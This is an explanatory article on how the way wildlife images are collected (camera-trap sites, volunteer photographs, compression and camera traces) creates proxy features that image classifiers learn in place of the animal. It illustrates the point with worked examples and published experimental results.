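# How data collection creates proxy features that models learn in place of the intended target

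## Camera traps, volunteer photographs and the idea of a proxy feature

An image classifier learns to name what a photograph shows from labelled examples. If the people who gathered them mostly photographed one animal in one kind of place, the place predicts the animal's name, and the model may learn to rely on the place. Wildlife photography offers some of the best evidence of this, because ecologists usually record each picture's site, date and camera.

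*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows, each with the five labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, scored highest. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For cows on a beach, it returned "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", but no label for the animals. For the third photograph, also taken by the water, it returned "mammal" at 0.96 but not "cow".

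Three pictures prove very little. "Cow" may have been sixth on the list, and the animals by the sea may have been harder to see for other reasons. The paper uses the pictures as an illustration and devotes the rest of its text to a controlled test. Still, the pictures give reason to suspect that the grass contributed to the 0.99 score in the pasture.

### What a classifier minimises, and what its score measures

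A supervised image classifier takes in pixels and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. "Supervised" means that every training picture comes with its correct label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce a quantity called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy: for a picture whose correct label is $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y$$

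where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gave to that label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The picture enters this formula only through $p_y$. No term marks which pixels belong to the animal, so for the same $p_y$, a correct answer based on the grass gets the same loss as one based on the cow. Common refinements, such as weighting the loss by species, don't change this. Beery, Cole and Gjoka (2020), in *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset*, multiplied the loss by $(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^{n_y})$, where $n_y$ is the number of training pictures of the species and $\beta$ was 0.9. This gives a species with a single picture about ten times the weight per picture of a very common one.

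Developers usually test a trained model on pictures held back at random from the same collection as the training pictures, so both sets share the same accidental patterns. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the consequence with a toy example, in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could therefore distinguish them: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. A test drawn from the same images cannot show which feature the network uses, because all three give the right answers. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

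A high test score shows that the model has learned some rule that works on pictures like the training pictures. Finding out which rule it learned requires testing it on pictures for which the possible rules give different answers, such as a cow on a beach.

### How camera traps gather pictures

A camera trap is a camera that biologists fix in one place to take pictures automatically. Most commercial models use a passive infrared sensor. To detect an animal, the sensor needs both movement and a temperature difference between the animal and its surroundings, according to *WiseEye*, a paper on a programmable camera-trap design. The sensor misses some animals that walk through its detection zone and sometimes triggers the camera when no animal is there.

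Those false triggers produce many empty frames. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (Beery, Morris and Perona, 2019) reports that wind in the trees, a passing car or a hiker can trigger up to 70% of the photographs at a given location. In the 2020 collection, which covered 552 locations in 12 countries, about half of all images were empty. Empty frames are a nuisance for ecologists, but they record what the background looks like without an animal.

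A camera trap usually takes several pictures each time it is triggered. The cameras in the 2018 study took bursts of one to five frames, about a second apart, and those in *Data from three camera trapping pilots in the Amsterdam Water Supply Dunes* took five frames at intervals of 0.4 seconds. Frames this close together are almost identical. If a random split puts the second frame of a burst in the training set and the third in the test set, the test partly measures how well the model has memorized its training images. Beery and colleagues guarded against this in 2018 by training on even days and testing on odd days at the same cameras. They also kept another set of cameras out of training altogether.

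About once a month, biologists visited those cameras to change the batteries and memory cards. Specialists then labeled the pictures by species and removed the empty ones. When a frame was too dark or blurred to judge, they looked at a clearer frame from the same burst and tracked the animal between the two.

The same paper describes camera traps as free of photographer bias because the trigger is automatic, which is true of the moment of exposure but not of the site. *Inventory of medium- to large-sized wild mammals from District Nagar, Gilgit-Baltistan, Pakistan* describes fastening each camera to a trunk, rock or stick, setting its direction and angle to suit the terrain and the expected movements of animals, and clearing away vegetation in front of the lens. People made these choices once per site, and the choices affected every frame until someone moved the camera. The 2018 study used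 57,868 images from 20 locations, nearly 2,900 per location on average, and each location had its own mix of species.

### How volunteers gather pictures

iNaturalist, a website and app launched in 2008, collects photographs and sound recordings of wild organisms from the public. This is citizen science, data collection by volunteers, and here a person makes every choice that the camera trap leaves to a sensor. In their 2026 guide for researchers, Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, describe observers who decide when, where and what to record, and who tend to report larger, rarer and more colourful species. The pictures differ accordingly. A camera trap may catch the flank of an animal too big for the frame, or a speck in the distance. A volunteer generally uploads a picture in which the animal is the obvious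 subject.

Identification is a group effort. Anyone may propose a name, and the site gives experts no extra weight. For each candidate name, iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* sets out this score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agreements}}{\text{agreements} + \text{disagreements} + \text{ancestor disagreements}}$$

Someone who accepts the broader group but rejects the finer name registers an "ancestor disagreement". The site adopts the most specific name that has at least two identifications and a score above two thirds, so three votes out of four are enough but two out of three are not. If one person proposes a kingsnake and another a rattlesnake, the community identification falls back to "snakes".

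According to iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, an observation becomes "research grade" when the community agrees on a species (or, in some cases, a broader group) and the record has a date, a location, a photograph or sound, and a wild organism as its subject. The grade is a check on the name and the record-keeping, not on whether every photograph of a species has the same sort of background.

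The grade also doesn't decide which pictures train the site's own identification model. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, last updated in November 2024, a species needs at least 100 photographs from at least 60 observations to be included, with no more than five from any one observation. Observations don't have to be research grade, though those with a matching community identification get priority. A 2019 post in the forum thread *What Image(s) Are Used for "Training" Computer Vision?* says the model "is trained to recognize iNaturalist photos of a certain taxon". The post adds that the model would probably do badly on pinned insects, since most of its training pictures show living things where someone found them, and few show an insect on a white background.

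### The vocabulary

Five terms are enough to describe what can go wrong with either kind of picture.

| Term | Meaning | Wildlife example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended target | What the developers want the model to respond to | The coyote in a camera-trap frame |
| Cue | Any information in the input that helps to predict the label in the training data | The coyote's ears, and also the boulder behind it if that camera mostly catches coyotes |
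| Proxy feature | A cue that the model relies on although it is not the intended target, and that can stop predicting the label when conditions change | Grass, for a model that finds cows by their pasture |
| Collection variable | A fact about how someone gathered an example, such as the site, camera, date, observer or source dataset | The camera model, which settles whether night pictures have an infrared or a white flash |
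| Distribution shift | A difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use | A model trained on summer pictures meets the same clearing under snow |

A cue in the data is a proxy feature only if a model relies on it. Counting pictures is enough to establish that grass is a cue for cows, but showing that a particular model relies on the grass takes an experiment on that model. It is easy to read too much into casual evidence. In the comments under iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.11) with 1,256 new taxa*, a reader said the software had suggested insects for a photograph of grass because many insect photographs have grass in them. This describes a cue, but a reply in the same thread pointed out that the site filters its suggestions to the broad group that someone has already entered, so a prior identification of "insect" could produce insect suggestions for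 almost any picture.

A model can learn a collection variable from the traces it leaves in a picture, even when the variable itself isn't visible. For example, the site number is recorded in a spreadsheet, but the model can identify the site from the boulder in the frame. One variable can leave several traces, as a site does by determining the background, the camera angle and often the type of flash.

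Distribution shift is the wider term, and it includes changes that do no harm. Moving the boulder affects only a model that uses the boulder. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) notes that camera-trap imagery has become a reference case of distribution shift in machine learning, mainly because of what happens when a model moves to a new site. The shift can also happen while the camera stays in place. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 camera traps for at least six months each and found marked changes in both backgrounds and species from one interval to the next. They also tested BioCLIP 2, a recent model trained on a very broad range of organisms, without adapting it to any site. It exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 of the cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at another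 162. This spread shows that location still matters for current models, but not how much of the difference comes from proxy features and how much from sites where the animals are harder to identify.

### Wrong labels and too few pictures

Wrong labels also lower a classifier's accuracy and are easy to confuse with a proxy feature. In the Caltech camera-trap data used for the 2019 challenge, Beery and colleagues put annotation error at up to 5%. For iNaturalist, Callaghan and colleagues cite an accuracy experiment in which 1% of research-grade observations had the wrong name and a further 8% were uncertain. Experts can correct such errors one at a time. But a proxy feature can form even when every label is correct. A model trained on correctly labelled photographs of cows on pasture can still learn to rely on the grass, and more careful labelling would not prevent this.

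Some images in Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of more than three million camera-trap images, have both faults. A single species label sometimes covers up to ten frames, although the animal appears in only a few of them. An empty frame labelled "zebra" is mislabelled, and it also leaves a model in training with only the background from which to predict "zebra".

The other fault is a shortage of pictures. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) points out that classifiers generally do worse on species with few examples. The natural remedy is to collect more pictures of those species, but more pictures from the same cameras bring more of the same backgrounds. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Schneider and colleagues that shows both effects in one set of models. Recall, the share of a species' pictures that a model identifies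 correctly, averaged 0.75 for species with fewer than 500 training images and 0.97 for those with more than 1,000. The best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. Tests at familiar sites can therefore reveal a shortage of pictures, but detecting reliance on a site's background requires tests at new sites.

The number of training images may matter less now than it did when Schneider's team worked. Fergus adapted an openly released classifier to British wildlife and got similar accuracy on unfamiliar pictures with a tenth of his training images (about 150 per class) as with all of them. A collection can still lack variety, and that kind of shortage is hard to distinguish from a proxy feature. A species photographed at only one site, for example, has too few backgrounds, however many pictures there are.

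### From dataset bias to shortcut learning

Computer-vision researchers first studied the problem under the name "dataset bias". In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros played a game they called "Name That Dataset", training a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections to identify which collection an image came from. The classifier got 39% right, compared with 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added data. Most of the collections aimed to sample the visual world broadly, so they should have been nearly impossible to tell apart.

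The collections had different purposes, and some contained more city scenes while others contained more countryside. A second test therefore used only cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier identified the correct collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection had more side views, and another had more racing cars.

These signatures also affected recognition. Averaged over six collections, a car classifier scored 53.4% on the collection it was trained on and 27.5% on the others. The comparison is rough because some collections were easier than others; a person classifier trained on ImageNet did better on the other collections than on ImageNet. Torralba and Efros named four likely causes. Selection bias is a preference for certain kinds of image. Capture bias is a habit of photographing objects in similar ways. Label bias arises when annotators draw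 the boundaries of a category differently, and negative-set bias arises when the examples of "everything else" are unrepresentative. A follow-up, *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), traced capture bias to both the device and the collector's preferences in viewpoint and lighting. Camera-trap images differ from volunteers' phone photographs in nearly the same ways.

Comparing whole collections varies the subjects, photographers, cameras and labelling rules all at once. The 2018 camera-trap study kept the region and species the same but changed the camera location, and the error rate on whole images still roughly doubled.

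By 2020 researchers had reported many similar failures in medicine, language and other areas, and Geirhos and colleagues proposed "shortcut learning" as a common name for them. They defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan, and could then use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions. They connected shortcuts to older ideas, including what animal psychologists call unintended cue learning, and repeated a colleague's story of rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They attributed shortcuts both to the opportunities a dataset offers and to the way a learner combines features into a rule.

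## How a collection habit becomes a cue that training rewards

A proxy feature forms when the way people collected images makes some detail predict the label, and training leads the model to rely on that detail. Whether a model relies on it depends on how well the other cues predict the label and how easily a network can learn them.

### How collection creates the correlation

A cue and a label often have a common cause. If one species lives in scrub and another in woodland, the habitat determines both which animal walks past the camera and what appears behind it. The trees then predict the species, although neither affects the other. This correlation exists in nature, and a field naturalist would use it too. It becomes a problem when the model is used somewhere with a different mix of animals.

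Choosing which examples to collect can create a correlation that doesn't exist in nature. Suppose visitors to a lake see 100 mallards and 100 grebes, with half of each species among the reeds and half on open water. They photograph every grebe, but only the mallards on open water. The collection then has 100 grebes, half of them in reeds, and 50 mallards, none of them in reeds. Every bird photographed in reeds is therefore a grebe, although a bird in the reeds at the lake was equally likely to be either species.

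Pooling harmless collections can also produce a misleading one. If all the pictures from one source share a watermark, it can't help a model predict their labels. Once someone adds pictures from a source with a different mix of labels, the watermark helps predict the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. They also mention cancer detectors that relied on the staining pattern of a particular scanner or laboratory because it was associated with malignant samples.

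### Two sites and two species

Suppose a biologist pools 200 pictures from two cameras.

| | Coyotes | Bobcats |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 90 | 10 |
| Site B | 10 | 90 |

Cramér's V measures how strongly two categorical variables are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The formula is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $k$ is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The quantity $\chi^2$ compares each cell with the count it would have if site and species were unrelated, which here is 50. Every cell is off by 40 and contributes $40^2/50 = 32$, so $\chi^2$ is 128 and V is $\sqrt{128/200} = 0.8$.

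Now suppose that the animal's visible features, such as its ears and tail, point to the right species in 80% of frames at both sites. The best possible predictor adds the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) from the background and the features. The background at site A gives odds of nine to one for a coyote, or log-odds of 2.20. The features give odds of four to one for the species they resemble, or log-odds of 1.39. When the features point to a bobcat at site A, the total still favours a coyote by 0.81. The predictor therefore labels every animal at A a coyote and every animal at B a bobcat, whatever it looks like, and is right 90% of the time.

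The animal still affects the predictor's confidence, which is 97% when its features agree with the site and 69% when they don't. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, averages 0.50 per picture for a predictor that uses only the animal, 0.33 for one that uses only the site, and 0.25 for one that uses both. So training rewards a model for using the animal's features, but not for predicting against the site when the two disagree.

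At a new site that looks like A but has equal numbers of both species, the predictor predicts "coyote" every time and scores 50%. A model that used only the animal would score 80% there, although it would have done worse than the predictor in every test on pictures from the original cameras. Because the predictor is overconfident, its average loss at the new site is 0.88, higher than the 0.69 it would get by giving each species even odds.

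If the animal's features are right 95% of the time, their weight is ln 19, or 2.94, which is more than the site's. The best predictor then follows the animal and scores 95% at old and new sites alike. Proxies therefore matter most in dark or blurred frames, where the animal is hard to make out. If half the frames are clear (95%) and half are blurred (80%), the best predictor follows the animal in the clear frames and the site in the blurred ones. It scores 92.5% at the original sites but 72.5% at the new one, where using the animal alone would score 87.5%.

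*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) puts the general condition formally. It divides the input into a core feature and a spurious one, and requires that

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

During training, the spurious feature adds information about the label $y$ beyond what the core feature provides, but it adds none when the model is in use. The background at site A meets this condition whether the animal's features predict the label correctly 80% or 95% of the time. If they always predicted it correctly, the background would add no information. A model that followed the statistics perfectly would then gain nothing by using it, though real networks sometimes use such a cue anyway.

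### Underspecification and simplicity bias

Suppose that every coyote was at A, every bobcat was at B, and the animals were perfectly recognisable. A model could use either the location or the animal's appearance and get every training picture right. Researchers call this underspecification. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises a 2020 paper by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, as showing that the problem is widespread across machine-learning domains and that models with equivalent training performance diverge in deployment.

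Underspecification leaves open which of these models training will produce. In a well-known experiment, repeated runs didn't split between the cues, as they should have if the outcome were a matter of luck. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half of the image gave the answer.

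Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of these pairs all reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Shuffling the digits between test images scrambled the networks' outputs, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect. One of the four networks scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles weren't too hard to learn.

Standard training's tendency to find simple rules is called simplicity bias. Shah's team measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. They then built artificial data in which the simplest feature was less accurate than the others. It needed only one straight piece but could be right only 95% of the time, while each of the other features could be right every time but needed six pieces. The networks relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%. Without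 that feature, networks of the same sizes learned the others and scored 100%.

This result is stronger than anything in the two-site example, because the networks lost accuracy on familiar data, but it is also the most artificial. Shah and colleagues conjecture that it extends to other datasets, and note that their search over training settings doesn't prove that ordinary training must fail. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier measures of simplicity bias depended on carefully controlled datasets.

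There is also evidence that the bias is usually less extreme. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features kept some predictive power when each simple feature identified only a particular subgroup of the data. A boulder in a camera-trap frame is such a cue, since it helps identify only one site's animals. The paper also cites work in which researchers recovered the core features by retraining only a network's last layer. Those networks had learned to detect the intended target but gave it too little weight.

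### Why backgrounds are easy to use

A cue can be easy to learn for reasons other than a straight decision boundary. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). The paper counts a network's reliance on a cue as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the reliance of the statistically best classifier. By this standard, the two-site predictor has no bias, even if it performs badly at a new site.

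The networks they trained did show a bias. In one test, each image contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, and both colours helped to predict the label. When the circle was larger, a standard network relied too much on its colour, even when that was the less reliable cue. This matters for camera traps, where the background may fill nearly the whole frame and the animal only a small part.

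The researchers found a similar result with photographs. They used Waterbirds, a benchmark of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds, and held the bird's predictivity at 99% while they varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for the best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy.

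Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off in a simple two-layer network. If $a$ is a cue's strength in the input and $\mu$ is a number that rises with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

By this formula, a cue that is right 85% of the time overtakes one that is right 90% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations, so this figure is only a rough guide. The two properties are also not fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability differently and found that it rose as the shortcut's correlation with the label increased.

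### Gradient starvation

A model learns in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. With cross-entropy loss, a picture's contribution to a step is proportional to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a picture it already classifies correctly with high confidence changes the model very little.

In the two-site example, an untrained model gives each species a probability of 0.5, so every picture pushes with a strength of 0.5. Suppose the model learns the sites first. The 180 typical pictures then push with a strength of only 0.1, and the average over all 200 falls to 0.18, so the pressure to learn the animal's features drops by almost two thirds. Half of the remaining pressure comes from the 20 exceptions, the bobcats at A and the coyotes at B, which the model confidently misclassifies. Without these exceptions, the pressure would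 keep shrinking towards zero.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved that it occurs when there are two classes, two features whose learning is linked, and a network so wide that its internal features barely change during training. Under those conditions, strengthening the dominant feature weakens the trained network's response to the other.

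The researchers' clearest demonstration used points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers didn't get the network to use the vertical coordinate.

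In a second experiment, which resembles the case of the two sites, a network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 90% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0% in the test.

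Colour was the better cue in training, so even an ideal learner would have followed it, and the drop from 91.1% to 23.7% is not evidence of starvation on its own. The researchers got stronger evidence by adding a penalty on large outputs, which their theory predicts will stop one feature from starving another. With the penalty, the network still learned the colour but also learned the shape, and its test score rose to 68.4%. They chose the penalty's settings with access to the test conditions, which developers don't normally have.

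*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses starvation to explain why networks trained on texture images learned from a few coarse patterns even though fine detail was more predictive. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature still works at test time, because ignoring the weaker features protects the network from overfitting.

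### When more data strengthens a proxy

Simplicity doesn't always favour the proxy. Telling a coyote from a bobcat may take less learning than memorising what hundreds of camera sites look like. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost of a rule is

$$\text{cost of describing the rule} + N \times \text{average cost of its errors per picture}$$

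where $N$ is the number of pictures. With few pictures, a simple rule wins even if it is inaccurate. With many, the most accurate rule wins, however complicated it is.

More pictures can therefore eventually make the intended target worth learning when the proxy is simple but less accurate, but they can also make a complicated proxy worth learning if it adds accuracy. In the two-site example, using the site as well as the animal saves about 0.36 bits per picture. If describing the two backgrounds took an extra 1,000 bits, the total saving would exceed that after about 2,800 pictures.

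Marty's team tested both cases on handwritten digits. To create a complicated proxy, they added small watermarks to the images, using a different set of random patterns for each simulated environment. Networks relied on the digit's shape at moderate data sizes, then switched to the watermarks as the data grew. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that the rules share no features, whereas the real networks moved gradually from one rule to the other. Even so, the result suggests that collecting more pictures from the same cameras may not stop a model from relying on cues specific to those cameras.

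### Traces of the camera in vision models

The experiments so far mostly used small or artificial datasets. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for collection variables in 47 widely used vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict from those numbers how each picture was taken or processed.

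With some encoders trained to match images with captions, the classifier identified which of six JPEG compression settings had been used more than 80% of the time, against 17% for guessing. For camera settings, the researchers blacked out the central 95% of each picture so that the classifier couldn't rely on the subject. It still identified which of nine manufacturers had made the camera more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some, against 11% for guessing.

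They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with another kind of camera, usually an older one. They then tested whether an encoder could match one picture from a pair to the other in a collection. For some encoders, accuracy was nearly perfect when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the correct match, but fell below 85% when it came from the same type as the picture being matched. A shared camera type could therefore make an encoder score pictures of two different scenes as more similar than two pictures of the same scene.

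Ramos and colleagues couldn't establish the cause because retraining such models is expensive and many of the training sets are private. They found that encoders trained with heavy random changes to colour and sharpness carried weaker traces.

### Invisible Shortcuts

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026), written by many of the same researchers, tested whether encoders learn these traces because the traces predict what the picture shows. In the web images it examined, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Bird and kitchen pictures differed in exposure time.

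In their main experiment, the researchers controlled the strength of such a correlation. They took ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and defined 22 JPEG settings from 11 quality levels and two ways of storing colour. They randomly assigned one setting to each class, then recompressed every picture, using its class's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. Cramér's V between class and setting was roughly equal to that probability, so 10% gave about 0.1 and 80% about 0.8. They trained a new network on each version of the dataset.

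The researchers measured the effects in two ways. Encoding is how accurately a linear classifier can predict the compression setting from the network's features. Interference is how much the setting disrupts recognition. To measure interference, they identified each test picture by its most similar reference pictures. They did this first with the correct class sharing the test picture's compression setting, then with all the wrong classes sharing it. The interference score is the difference in accuracy between the two tests.

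Both measures rose with the correlation. When compression was independent of class, the classifier barely beat guessing. On ordinary test pictures, weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, but strong ones caused a substantial loss. On test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set, accuracy went up. As in the two-site pattern, the more a model relies on the proxy, the more accurate it appears, as long as the test shares the correlation.

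The networks also became better at detecting resizing, camera make and aperture, none of which the researchers had tied to the classes. Training on strong correlations seems to have made them more sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general. Measurements inside the networks support this. Every network detected compression in its early layers, but the one trained on the original pictures lost some of that information in its deeper layers, while the one trained on strongly correlated pictures kept it.

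A second experiment used real camera settings. From about 40 million web images that still had their camera data, the researchers sorted captions into 6,238 topics and drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The association between topic and camera settings (Cramér's V) was 0.166 in the weakest subset, 0.255 in a random sample, and 0.396 in the strongest. Networks trained on the strongest subset consistently showed more interference and had the worst recognition. Those trained on the weakest subset tended to show less interference and had the best recognition. The encoding results were less conclusive.

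The JPEG experiment shows that a correlation between a collection variable and the label can, by itself, make a network rely on that variable, and that a stronger correlation produces more reliance. It is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers assigned compression settings to classes at random and varied only how strongly the two were correlated. They got similar results with two other networks, and when they used image resizing instead of compression.

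The strengths were mostly artificial, however. In the original ImageNet-1k, V between class and JPEG setting is 0.047, about half the value at the 10% setting. In the larger ImageNet-21k, it is 0.067. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k were more sensitive, but the two collections differ in many other ways. The web-image subsets have higher and more natural values, though V is hard to compare between tables with very different numbers of categories.

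The result at zero correlation could also have another explanation. Random recompression gives the network examples of every class at many settings, which could in itself teach it to ignore compression. The researchers' test on computer-generated pictures is consistent with this. They saved all of those pictures with identical settings, but the trained network's features still revealed compression about 30% of the time, against 17% for guessing. They suggest that the image generator had copied compression traces from its own training data, but a network may also stay somewhat sensitive to any variation it has not been trained to ignore.

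Stojnić and colleagues then tried to remove the sensitivity in networks trained on the original ImageNet-1k. One method randomly changed colours, blurred pictures and turned some grey during training. The other left the trained network unchanged and added a layer trained to prevent a classifier from detecting the JPEG setting.

| Method | Compression read correctly (guessing: 17%) | Interference from compression | Interference from resizing | Interference from camera type | Recognition accuracy |
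|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Random changes in training | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The added layer was trained only on JPEG settings, yet it also reduced interference from resizing and camera type. Using both methods lowered accuracy on familiar pictures by 1.7 points. On less familiar ones, the random changes in training raised accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% for artistic renderings of the same classes and from 26.4% to 30.0% for sketches. The added layer also improved many released encoders on unfamiliar pictures, especially the most sensitive encoders, but it sometimes made a less sensitive one worse. Removing the traces has another drawback, since the networks trained on strongly correlated pictures were better at telling computer-generated images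 from real photographs.

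## Camera sites as cues

Camera traps produce strong correlations between site and species on their own, whereas Stojnić's team had to recompress images to create a strong correlation between compression and class. A camera fixed to one tree for months photographs the same scene in the same way, and only some of the region's animals walk past it. Anything that identifies the site therefore also helps to identify the species.

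### What a fixed camera holds constant

The scene is the most obvious constant at a site, but the mounting also fixes the camera's height and angle and the distance at which animals usually pass. One species may therefore appear at much the same size, and from the same side, in most of a site's pictures. Pictures also vary with the camera model. Beery and colleagues' 2018 paper shows three example sites, two with an infrared flash and one with a white flash. The puma classifier in *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* was trained on pictures from 11 camera brands, and the infrared images differed substantially between brands.

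All these details correlate with the labels because the mix of species varies from site to site. In *Automated single species identification in camera trap images*, Burkard, Francazi and colleagues looked for grey herons at 23 locations along six Swiss streams, using the same model of camera throughout. Herons appeared in 12.0% of one camera's daytime pictures and in none from three others. That camera took 1,545 of the 3,177 heron pictures, so nearly half of them show the same stretch of stream.

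A picture from that camera was about 18 times as likely to contain a heron as one from the other cameras. Yet Cramér's V between the two variables (that camera or another, heron or no heron) is only about 0.22, because herons were rare overall. V can therefore be low even for a strong cue when one label is rare.

Biologists choose a spot for each camera, such as a trail or a riverbank, and may also put out bait, which can change which animals come and how long they stay. The training images for *DeepFaune New England*, a classifier for north-eastern North America, come from both baited and unbaited sites. Maintenance also affects the collection, since a camera whose batteries fail in August adds no autumn pictures until someone replaces the batteries.

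### Twenty sites in the American Southwest

Beery's team wanted little to vary besides the camera site, so they picked their 20 locations at random from 140 in one region. The labels covered 15 animal categories, some for a single species ("coyote") and some for a group ("bird").

The researchers trained on 13,553 images taken on even days at ten locations and tested on 15,827 taken on odd days at the same locations. They alternated days because a single cut-off date would have added seasonal differences in vegetation and species between the training and test images. They also tested on 23,275 images from nine randomly chosen locations that supplied no training images, and used one more location to help decide when to stop training.

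They then trained two versions of Inception-v3, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. One used whole frames for training, and the other used images cropped to a box around the animal.

| Test pictures | Error at training sites | Error at new sites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | 19.06% | 41.04% | 2.15 |
| Whole frames, best of each burst | 14.92% | 28.69% | 1.92 |
| Cropped animals | 8.14% | 19.56% | 2.40 |
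| Cropped animals, best of each burst | 5.52% | 12.06% | 2.18 |

The "best of each burst" rows count a burst as correct if the network named the animal correctly in any of its frames. This is generous, since a user wouldn't know which frame's label to trust, but the error still roughly doubled at new sites.

These results exclude empty frames. The researchers had wondered whether a network that must also recognise empty frames would depend more on the background. Including them made little difference, with errors of 20.83% at the training sites and 41.08% at the new ones.

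More pictures from the same cameras didn't solve the problem either. With images cropped to the animal, going from a quarter of the training images to half raised accuracy at new sites by 2.4 points, and using all of them added only another 0.4. Adding training locations beyond the second, up to ten, made little difference, though the researchers expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten.

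"Recognition in Terra Incognita" estimates that a species needs about 20 times as many training examples to reach the same error at new camera sites as at sites seen in training (10,000 instead of 500). This estimate is shaky because it comes from lines that fit the data loosely (an average $r^2$ of 0.26), and because hardly any species can have had close to 10,000 examples in a training set of 13,553 images.

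A change in the overall frequency of each species could also have caused the drop. Beery and colleagues found similar frequencies in the two test sets and concluded that such a change was probably not the cause. But their check doesn't rule out a learned link between particular sites and particular species. In the earlier example with coyotes and bobcats, both species were equally common in the training data and at the new site, yet accuracy fell from 90% to 50%.

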